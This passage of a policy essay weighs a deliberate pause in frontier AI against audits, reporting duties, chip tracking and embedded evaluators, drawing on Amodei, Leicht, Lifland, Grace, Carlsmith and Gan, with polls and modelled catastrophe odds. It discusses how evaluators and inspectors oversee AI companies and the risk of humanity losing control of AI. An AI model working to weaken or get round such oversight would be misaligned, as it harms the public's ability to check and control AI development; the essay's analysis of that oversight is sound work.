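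A legislator who fears escalation can also write a limit into the law. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, a 2025 proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball, would make frontier developers disclose how they test for and reduce risks, but would not regulate development itself. It would also bar states from passing certain kinds of AI law for three years. Amodei instead wants a federal law that sets a minimum and lets states go further. The risk of escalation is clearly greater under his version, so opponents of a pause might do better to argue about such clauses than to reject disclosure altogether.

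### The same people support both

Campaigners for a pause usually also support audits and reporting duties. Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 letter, and both later backed SB 1047. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), he also supports Amodei's proposals for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. A suspicious reader might conclude that the milder rules are a way to get a pause without asking for one. That reader could point to Katja Grace's argument that even ignorant regulation slows things down as a motive for supporting such rules.

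A person's support for safety rules is weak evidence that they want a pause. Nearly everyone who wants a pause also wants safety rules, but many people who want safety rules reject a pause. Leicht wrote a long essay against pausing but favours transparency rules, whistleblower protections and outside audits. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Ball proposed disclosure requirements that didn't restrict development. By July 2026 he was working at OpenAI and had signed the pacing letter, but he said he didn't know whether or when development might need to slow.

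Other critics suspect the companies instead of the campaigners. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, told the companies to stop pretending their motives were "purely altruistic". If they didn't want to build superintelligence, he said, they could agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, called the proposed coordination "a cartel by any other name". Jensen Huang of Nvidia said AI labs stressed security problems because they planned to sell security products.

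Sacks is right that a company can slow down without a law, as Anthropic did when it put off its next training run. The signatories of the pacing letter had already given the usual answer, that competition puts a company at a disadvantage if it slows down alone. If the companies agreed among themselves to slow down, as Sacks suggests, they might also break competition law, which Gomez accuses them of wanting to bend.

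Whether the charge of self-interest is true can depend on the kind of rule. Unless the law exempts small companies, reporting duties burden them more than large ones. A compute cap that applies only to the largest developers restricts the leaders and lets others catch up. An agreement that all companies will progress at the same limited rate would keep the current leaders ahead. Amodei's essay gives some support to the worry about self-interest, since he says coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics who treat all these rules as one policy can't tell which of them would protect Anthropic and OpenAI.

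### Audits and chip tracking as tools for a pause

To enforce a pause, a government would have to know where AI chips are and what companies are doing with them. Chip tracking helps with the first, and auditors inside companies help with the second, so anyone who builds these tools for safety also seems to be making a pause possible.

Supporters say so openly. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying "any pacing commitments". Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the pacing letter, would start with more transparency about training, internal use and the pace of progress. He would then build ways for countries to check on one another, though he grants that countries might never need them. The letter is a request for tools that governments could use later.

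These tools would make a pause easier to enforce and easier for a rival to trust, and therefore probably more likely. Anyone who thinks that no government should ever be able to pause AI has a sound reason to oppose them. But the tools don't slow progress unless someone adds a limit, and they have other uses. Chip tracking can catch smugglers, and evaluators can check whether a company follows its own safety policy. Amodei cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff while the bank carries on its business.

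The overlap is also only partial. Inspectors enforcing a compute cap have to count chips and calculations, while evaluators judging whether a model is safe have to study how it behaves and how the company trains it. According to Zvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI published figures in November 2026 on how the "perplexity" of its models, a measure of how well they predict text, had improved during pre-training, and proposed this as a way to measure pacing. Perplexity might help inspectors follow the pace of progress, but a model that predicts text well can be safe or dangerous.

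Evaluators may not yet have enough access to check either limits on progress or compliance with safety and transparency rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wrote in early December that the labs were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. Evaluators need to see how a company trains its models to confirm that it has slowed down.

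### Amodei's outline for a single law

On 30 November Amodei put both kinds of policy into one proposal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles for a law on frontier AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises all five, and they fall into different categories:

| Principle | Kind of measure |
|---|---|
| Companies assess risks whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally | Guardrail |
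| Government agencies or licensed testers examine models, and regulators can block those that pose an unacceptable risk | Guardrail with a conditional stop |
| Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier company | Guardrail |
| Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successors, except for safety work | Throttle |
| Regulators block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match | Conditional stop |

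A legislator could vote for the evaluators and against the waiting period, or the other way round. Lifland's response shows how much the parts differ. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait of its own, which he thinks would delay the same milestones by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up.

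By contrast, he projects that Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. These figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty. Still, the postponement sounds the most like a pause of the three measures and causes the least delay. Only the longer waiting period would use up much of the American lead.

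People who want a slowdown also disagree about which of these measures to use. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Lifland prefers caps on research compute, and his group has argued that safety cases are currently the wrong basis for pacing. He supports giving the government power to block models but expects its judgements to be disputed, because the science of assessing risk is immature.

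Some politicians thought the whole outline was too weak. Representative Greg Casar, whose bill with Sanders would ban superintelligence, replied to Amodei, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

### Leicht's case that pause advocacy harms moderate rules

Leicht's main political argument against pause campaigns is that if politicians and voters treat the two kinds of policy as one, an unpopular pause could damage the reputation of ordinary safety rules. He wants governments to begin with transparency, safety reporting and whistleblower protections, then develop a market for independent audits. He would choose narrower rules for any remaining problems only after learning from these steps. He thinks the greatest threat to this plan is a fight over drastic measures that forces supporters of careful policy work to defend it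 in a presidential primary.

Campaigners often hope for a *radical flank effect*, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate version of it look reasonable. Leicht doubts that this will happen with AI, because in spring 2026 no moderate politician was proposing a milder pause. Moderate Democrats called the data-centre moratorium "idiocy" and "China First" within hours of its introduction. He predicts that politicians will condemn the pause because doing so is an easy way to show that their own proposals aren't hostile to technology. He also thinks that moderates who borrow from the movement will adopt its popular worries about jobs but leave out catastrophic risk.

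Leicht also argues that a pause in the United States alone could be worse than no pause. Money, chips and researchers would gradually move elsewhere, and the industry would restart where American voters had no influence over it. Campaigners usually answer that they want an international treaty. But a treaty takes years, and Leicht expects politicians to pass the domestic part before an election and leave the rest for later.

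Lifland's plan is one possible answer to this last point, although he wasn't writing about Leicht. Under the plan, the United States would pause first, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. This works only if politicians would lift a popular pause when the talks failed, and Leicht's account of election-year politics is a reason to doubt that. Holly Elmore, who organised protests against AI companies, gave a different reply during the 2023 debate. She argued that the public in most Western countries already dislikes AI, so campaigners should appeal to voters directly instead of worrying about how they look to insiders.

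Events since the spring have weakened Leicht's claim that no moderate version existed to benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the pacing letter by the end of July, and by December Amodei was calling for mandatory audits and a speed limit, but not a pause. He distanced himself from the pause, as Leicht predicted a moderate would, but used the contrast to ask for much stricter rules than he had wanted in January. The writer Jasmine Sun said on ChinaTalk that anger about data centres and fear of misaligned AI had "collided" and brought both safety and regulation to the top of the political agenda.

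It is hard to credit the pause movement with this, because the Hugging Face hack happened in the same months and Amodei cites it as one of his reasons. Leicht was also right that opponents would blur the distinction. Zvi noted that many critics of the pacing letter ignored the difference between preparing to slow down and slowing down, and that some equated signing it with joining the campaign against data centres. The letter had carefully avoided the word "pause", so moderates who want audits may face the same accusation even if every pause campaigner goes quiet.

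### What polls ask

Many poll questions combine the two policies, so they can't show whether the public sees them as separate. In spring 2025 Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit concerned with technology and national security, asked Americans which the government should prioritize: maintaining rules for AI safety and data security, "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", or developing AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant reducing those rules. 80% chose the first and 9% the second.

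Most Americans were therefore willing to accept some delay as a side effect of safety rules. The question presented slower development as a drawback, so the answers don't show that people want it for its own sake. The question also didn't specify how much development would slow, and someone who would accept a delay of two weeks might refuse one of two years.

The Future of Life Institute came closer to separating the two in a survey of 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. In it, 73% supported robust regulation of advanced AI. In a separate question, 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The 64% combines supporters of a conditional stop with supporters of a permanent ban, and both results come from an organisation that campaigns on the issue. That October, the institute also published a statement calling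 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement had more than 50,000 signatures, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

Support for regulation was nine points higher than support for holding superhuman AI back, so some people saw a difference. But the two figures add up to 137%, so at least 37% of respondents must have favoured both. The question about holding AI back also concerned systems that didn't exist yet. A better test would be to ask separately about a cap on training compute with no safety rules attached and an audit that doesn't delay any model. Neither survey included those questions, and both took place before the Hugging Face hack.

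## Whether a side-effect delay can replace a deliberate slowdown

Some people who want AI to develop more slowly would accept delay from any cause. If audits, reports and tests delayed development by a year, these people would get the extra time without having to win support for a pause. Today's rules cause far less delay than that. Even a rule that added an unavoidable 30-day wait to every six-month development cycle would take twelve cycles, or nearly seven years, to cause a year of delay.

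Suppose AI able to do nearly all office work would arrive in January 2030 without any policy, and some policy delays it until January 2031. The value of that extra year depends on who is slowed down, how capable the models are when the delay begins, whether researchers use the time for safety work, whether the delay can end, and whether the public knew its purpose. A side-effect delay does badly on most of these points, but a deliberate slowdown can too.

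### Who loses the year

If the policy slows only the leading company, and its closest competitor is six months behind, the competitor gets there in July 2030. The delay is then six months instead of a year, and a different company leads. If that company is less careful, the policy may have made things worse. A rule that only small companies struggle to follow wouldn't change the date.

Side-effect delay is often uneven, because a vague duty causes the longest delay at the company that reads it most strictly. That company then falls behind its competitors. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that since 2025 OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

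Opponents of regulation often claim that rules for large developers protect those developers from newcomers. Zvi, in *AI #132 Part 2*, calls this a "zombie lie" when the rules exempt newcomers. He is right about the direct effect, since the rules don't delay an exempt company. But the exemption is a drawback for anyone who wanted the whole field to slow down.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, gives a hypothetical example with two countries in the tenth essay of a series on AI alignment. If your country builds superintelligence first, the chance of human extinction is 50%. If your rival does, it is 60%. If both go slowly, it is 10%. A one-year delay that affects only your country could put the rival ahead and raise the risk by 10 percentage points, whereas a slowdown by both countries would lower it by 40.

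Carlsmith uses the example to argue that an AI race needn't be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the example, a country that expects its rival to go slowly has good reason to do the same, unless it values winning enough to accept an extinction risk 40 percentage points higher. Each country therefore needs to believe that the other is holding back. A government can offer a pause as evidence, at least if inspectors can check it. A backlog of audits is much less convincing, because the rival would expect it to clear.

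### How capable the models are when the time comes

A government that orders a halt can choose when it starts, whereas side-effect delay comes whenever complying with the rules takes time. A yearly audit takes about as long for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, so much of the imagined year of delay might pass before models were dangerous enough to worry about.

Waits of a fixed length are a partial exception. If AI research tools shorten a development cycle from 180 days to 60, a 30-day wait makes each cycle 50% longer instead of 17%. The rule would then slow development most when development was fastest, without anyone announcing that the dangerous period had begun. But AI would presumably speed up testing and paperwork as well, so the 30 days might shrink to five. Legislators could prevent this by fixing the length of the wait in law, as Amodei proposes with his 60 to 90 days, but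 the wait would then be a deliberate slowdown.

It is unclear when the year would be most useful. Safety knowledge that researchers gain early can protect against every later model, but they may learn more from stronger ones. Carlsmith also mentions that a delay may be more dangerous later, which is a reason to slow down early. If AI improves people's ability to build biological weapons faster than it improves defences against them, a year with stronger models is riskier than a year with weaker ones. Safety conditions that stop work only when a danger appears can time the delay better than a fixed date or reporting requirements, provided the tests detect the danger.

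### Whether researchers use the year for safety

A delay lowers risk by giving safety researchers more time before each new level of capability arrives, but raises it by prolonging the world's exposure to each model that is already dangerous. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan compares the two effects for a company that uses half its compute for capability research and about 15% for safety. He calculates what happens if the company moves a little compute from capability research to customers, which slows development but adds nothing to safety research.

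On his scale, the extra safety knowledge lowers risk by 1.00 and the longer exposure raises it by 0.18, for a net benefit of 0.82. If safety research is only a tenth as productive as he assumes, the two figures become 0.56 and 0.90, and slowing down increases the risk. Slowing down usually lowers risk in his model, but below about 16% of the assumed productivity, researchers learn too little from the extra time to offset the longer exposure.

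Adding compute to safety research reduces risk more than slowing down does. If the company takes the same small amount of compute from customers and gives it to safety researchers, risk falls by 3.29, four times the benefit of slower development alone. If the compute comes from capability research instead, the company gets both benefits, and about four fifths of the total comes from the extra safety research. A compliance delay doesn't by itself move any compute to safety research, so it provides only the benefit of slower development.

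The company can become much safer without any delay. In Gan's main case, full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If customers give up some compute to safety research, most of it early on, the chance falls to 51% and every new capability still arrives on time. Over the 18 months he studies, customers lose the equivalent of about two months of average service. With the same limit on customers' losses, the best rule he tested that also slows capability research lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than one more percentage point.

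That comparison assumes that once development is complete, customers can use the compute that capability research no longer needs. If they can't, finishing early is worth less to them, and taking some compute from capability research for safety becomes the smaller sacrifice.

A 12-month halt at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe further, to 40%, but Gan put that figure into the model as an assumption. His model therefore can't tell us whether a real year of delay would have that effect, though it can show how much the effect depends on what researchers learn. The table applies his formulas to a 12-month halt during which the company's stock of compute stops growing too, so that development later resumes exactly where it stopped:

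| Safety learning during the halt | Danger from later models, compared with no halt | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | about 76% |
| Half the usual rate | 60% | about 57% |
| The usual rate | 36% | 40% |

Only the 40% figure is Gan's. He assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company learns something just by studying the models it already runs. The middle row is therefore roughly what the year would provide if the company gave safety researchers no compute.

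Complying with the rules could speed up or slow down how quickly a company learns about safety. A legally required test counts as safety work if it uncovers a fault nobody knew about. A quarterly summary of known risks teaches the company little, and writing it may take safety researchers away from their research. A year's delay spent on such tests would therefore be far more useful than one spent on summaries.

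Companies probably won't spend much of an extra year on safety research unless someone requires it. Gan cites Anthropic's figure that it used about 6% of its research compute for safety in one week of 2026. In 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then to research on aligning superintelligence, and a year later Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. A pause that only stopped training wouldn't meet such a target either, so many deliberate slowdowns have the same problem.

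### Whether the year can end

Lawmakers could not keep a side-effect delay going or easily stop it. A 12-month ban, by contrast, ends on a known date unless they renew it. To end a side-effect delay, they would have to work out which duties were causing it and repeal or simplify them, and each duty has supporters who want it for other reasons. The delay may also end before anyone wants it to, as it largely did when China's chatbot assessments became routine.

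In 2023 Matthew Barnett warned that a pause could become indefinite, as some supposedly temporary restrictions on other technologies had. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, calls this risk low. She compares people who worry about it to someone who is on fire but doesn't want to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. If advanced AI is as valuable as its supporters think, she argues, people won't forget about it. Anyone who refuses a pause for fear that later generations will never end it is assuming that we are much more capable of acting than they will be.

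Grace admits she may be missing something, and one possibility is that a ban can last even if everyone remembers what it prevents. The American ban on trials of strep A vaccines, one of the examples in her 2022 essay, lasted about three decades. The people a vaccine would have saved couldn't campaign for it because they didn't know who they were. AI companies know what a pause costs them and have plenty of money for lobbying, so they would probably end one sooner. They would have more trouble ending a rule that requires proof of safety nobody knows how to provide, because legislators would have to drop the standard instead of letting a ban expire.

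Some proposals deliberately make a pause hard to end. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a plan for a "hardwired pause" on training new frontier models. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, it would last perhaps ten years. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. As these replaced the older chips, companies would lose the hardware for a sudden race when the pause ended, which would avoid much of the usual overhang. But if the pause turned out to be a mistake, governments couldn't quickly reverse it, because factories would first have to make training chips again.

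Carlsmith prefers a system for deciding at each stage of development whether the next one may begin. He thinks supporters of a pause sometimes set the standard for resuming too high, for example by demanding a formal proof of safety. Other dangers, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war, continue during a pause, so at some point another year of waiting may add more risk than it removes. A regulator can act on this only if it has the power to let work resume, and nobody has that power over a delay that comes from dozens of separate duties.

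### Whether the public knew the purpose

In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group behind the hardwired pause respond to the objection that their plan would slow AI with "That, of course, is the point." Voters who dislike this openly stated aim can oppose it, and supporters can complain if AI doesn't slow down.

If campaigners support a reporting rule for its delay but defend it in public as a source of information, they can't easily object when a legislature makes reporting faster, because the rule still provides the information without the delay. Something similar happened in Texas, where the state resumed issuing environmental permits for data centres once the governor's office was satisfied with the information on local effects, regardless of whether AI had become any safer.

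A government can also slow AI for reasons that supporters of a slowdown consider bad. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to block Anthropic's Claude Fable. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira said officials had acted from bad motives and "like a clown show", but he welcomed the decision because it proved that the government could act against an AI company. Prakash Narayanan, also on the programme, agreed that the industry had been deluded in thinking itself untouchable, but warned that such unstructured regulation looked selective and would make technology companies mistrust the government.

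That mistrust could make a verified pause harder to achieve later. Such a pause would need companies to give inspectors access and honest information, and companies have less reason to cooperate if they think officials use safety as a pretext. The block was also not much of a pause, since Anthropic could presumably continue to develop its next model.

### Backing unrelated rules because they slow AI

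Matthew Barnett discussed using unrelated rules more deliberately in *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* (2022). Artists were protesting against AI-generated images at the time, and some wanted stricter copyright law. Some of Barnett's friends, who feared an AI catastrophe, thought it might be worth helping the artists simply because their proposals would slow AI down. Barnett objected to campaigning for the artists' policies as "better than nothing", which he thought might be mildly dishonest and would probably backfire. He had no problem with saying that he favoured delay for different reasons.

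He mainly argues that AI development has several inputs, including compute, data and algorithms. A rule that blocks one of them lets the others continue, so it affects what sort of AI companies build as well as when they build it. In his example, a strict copyright law allows companies to train only on public domain material. Their models might then resemble a person from more than 95 years ago. Researchers might also lose access to particular data they needed to make AI behave well. A country that has built its AI regulation around copyright may then find it hard to switch to something better.

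Several commenters were unconvinced. One suggested that the data that would help with safety is mostly private anyway, so a copyright law would hardly affect it. Another replied that for Barnett's objection to hold, the law would have to hinder safety research more than risky research, and he hadn't explained why it would. A third shared Barnett's doubts for a different reason, that copyright restrictions might slow responsible developers in Western countries without affecting less responsible ones elsewhere.

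The commenters found a real gap in Barnett's example, but his general point still holds. A rule written to protect illustrators will affect AI safety only by accident, and there is no reason to expect that effect to be good. Barnett did make an exception. He thought supporting badly designed rules would be "desperate, but sensible" if very powerful AI was less than five years away. People who take OpenAI's 2028 target for an automated AI researcher seriously can cite this exception to support such rules. But the rules would have to cause substantial delay within a few years, and a copyright law that spends most of that time in the courts may not.

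*conflicted on ai politics* describes being torn over critics who want AI to slow down but mostly look for reasons to oppose change. Successful political movements usually need allies with different values, but the essay argues that the same habit of stopping people from building things has done great harm in housing, nuclear power and genetically modified crops. If campaigners help to strengthen that habit, it will affect other fields as well as AI.

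### Grace's view that too little regulation costs more

In the same November post, which she says she wrote very quickly, Grace complains that sophisticated people seem to worry most about over-regulating AI or choosing slightly wrong rules. She considers the stakes of over-regulation "minuscule compared to the stakes of underregulating". She expects that legislators who get the details wrong will usually slow AI unintentionally, and she counts that slowing among the small harms of over-regulation. On this view, legislators should act even if they aren't sure which rules are best.

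Carlsmith roughly estimates how much a year of delay must lower the risk from AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people, or 0.75%, die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence would immediately end both those deaths and that risk, he concludes, a year of delay is worthwhile to someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term survival if it lowers the risk from AI by at least about 0.1 percentage points. For someone who cares mainly about people alive today, the threshold is about 1 percentage point.

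If the imagined year of delay cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, it would pass this test easily, and it would still pass if it cut the chance from 10% to 9%. So if the delay makes AI substantially safer, Grace is right that its downside is comparatively small. But if people learn nothing about safety during the year, the chance of catastrophe rises slightly, and the delay fails the test however dangerous AI is. Her comparison therefore supports unintended slowing only if people use some of the time to improve safety.

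Grace's argument is weaker when she treats badly made rules as mostly a form of slowing. A bad rule can also pull safety researchers away from their work, hold back only the companies that obey it, or push development into places with less oversight. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* uses short stories to show how heavy regulation could do more harm than good, but they don't establish that such failures are common. The harm in these cases comes from which companies and researchers lose time, so an overall slowdown doesn't make up for it, even if Grace may be able to reply correctly that most mistakes would still slow AI overall.

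### Carlsmith's support for restraint and its four risks

Carlsmith uses "capability restraint" for any effort to hold back AI development so that safety research can keep up. He argues that humanity will lose control if it needs more time at some stage to make the next generation of AI safe and doesn't take it. People who accept that this situation is realistic but reject restraint, he says, are left with "our plan is to die". He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would probably hold back superintelligence for several years. For now, he mainly wants governments to develop the ability to slow AI if stronger evidence shows that they need to.

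He also lists ways in which restraint could do more harm than good, and his warnings affect the two kinds of delay differently:

- He worries most about concentrated power. An international limit needs someone to decide which projects may continue, and that body could abuse its position. Reporting duties give officials much less control.
- Restraint could give up ground to authoritarian states. This counts against any long delay in democratic countries alone, whatever causes it.
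- Poorly designed restraint could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Modest safety rules may attract less anger than a pause at first, but more if voters learn that the rules' supporters secretly wanted the delay.
- An overhang could release years of progress at once. Rules that let research continue leave fewer methods and chips unused than a complete halt does.

Three of the four warnings therefore seem to favour milder rules. But milder rules alone aren't enough for Carlsmith, because a government that has only slowed AI by accident still has no way to stop it when the evidence of danger grows. Testing and disclosure can supply that evidence. He is more hopeful about domestic regulation than about treaties, and would make it illegal for a company to go ahead with work that might endanger humanity until a neutral third party certified that it met clear safety standards. He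 would therefore stop such work conditionally, and openly accept whatever delay the standards cause.

People who want a firmer commitment might object that Carlsmith allows too many exceptions. He accepts that the trade-offs may eventually count against restraint even while AI still poses a serious risk. A company or government that wants to continue can always say that they already do, much as Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in cases where competitors are close behind. Someone with Grace's view would probably see this as the excessive worry about over-regulation that she describes.

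Critics on the other side doubt that international restraint can work. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* says the world had five recognised nuclear states when governments agreed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and four more countries have built the bomb since. It credits American military protection, more than the treaty, with keeping most other countries from doing the same. Nine nuclear states after more than half a century could also count as a fair success, but one country breaking an AI agreement might be enough to ruin it.

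Carlsmith expects countries to use both rewards and pressure to bring about a deliberate slowdown, rather than rely on purely voluntary agreement. He concedes that cyber-attacks or military strikes on forbidden projects could start a war between great powers. Delay caused by safety and transparency rules is unlikely to start such a war, but it does not restrain a country that has no such rules.

### The case for fast progress

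People who want fast progress see delay as a loss of the medicines, inventions and income that better AI would have brought sooner. They may accept some rules, but they want each one to prevent enough harm to justify the losses it causes. *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk* welcomes the US government's attention to cybersecurity but complains that lobbyists have used fears of human extinction to promote burdensome rules. It argues that no regulation is better than rules that stifle an industry when the danger is very small.

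In Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two writers who call themselves long-standing proponents of technological progress accept that AI agents can do serious damage even without a will of their own. But they want people who predict catastrophe to spell out the steps that lead to it, because in their experience new risks usually resemble old ones and need less sweeping remedies. This demand is reasonable for a rule meant to prevent a particular harm, such as theft of a model. It is harder to meet for a pause, because much of the reason for pausing is that researchers don't yet know which safeguards will work.

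On this view, when a rule delays progress by a year as a side effect, the delay is just one of the rule's drawbacks. People who want fast progress can therefore join supporters of ordinary safety rules in asking for faster tests.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more formal version of the argument in 2026. If safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen people's lives, then those who die during each year of delay miss that benefit. Bostrom counts only the interests of people already alive, but he still concludes that a slowdown of up to a few years can be worthwhile at the right moment. He argues that the value of a delay depends on how quickly the risk falls during it, even if the risk starts as high as 99%. By this reasoning, the imagined year is worthwhile if it goes to productive safety research and a pure loss if it doesn't. Carlsmith objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations,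 whose interests would justify waiting longer.

Supporters of a slowdown also reply that people would lose less than it seems. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that even if frontier development stopped today, existing models could support years of innovation and economic growth, given enough data centres. As 80,000 Hours says, people could go on using ChatGPT or Claude exactly as they do now. They would still miss out on whatever only a stronger model could have achieved, such as a cure that today's AI can't find. But a ban on training larger models could deprive the public of less than mild-sounding rules that discourage hospitals and schools from using existing ones.
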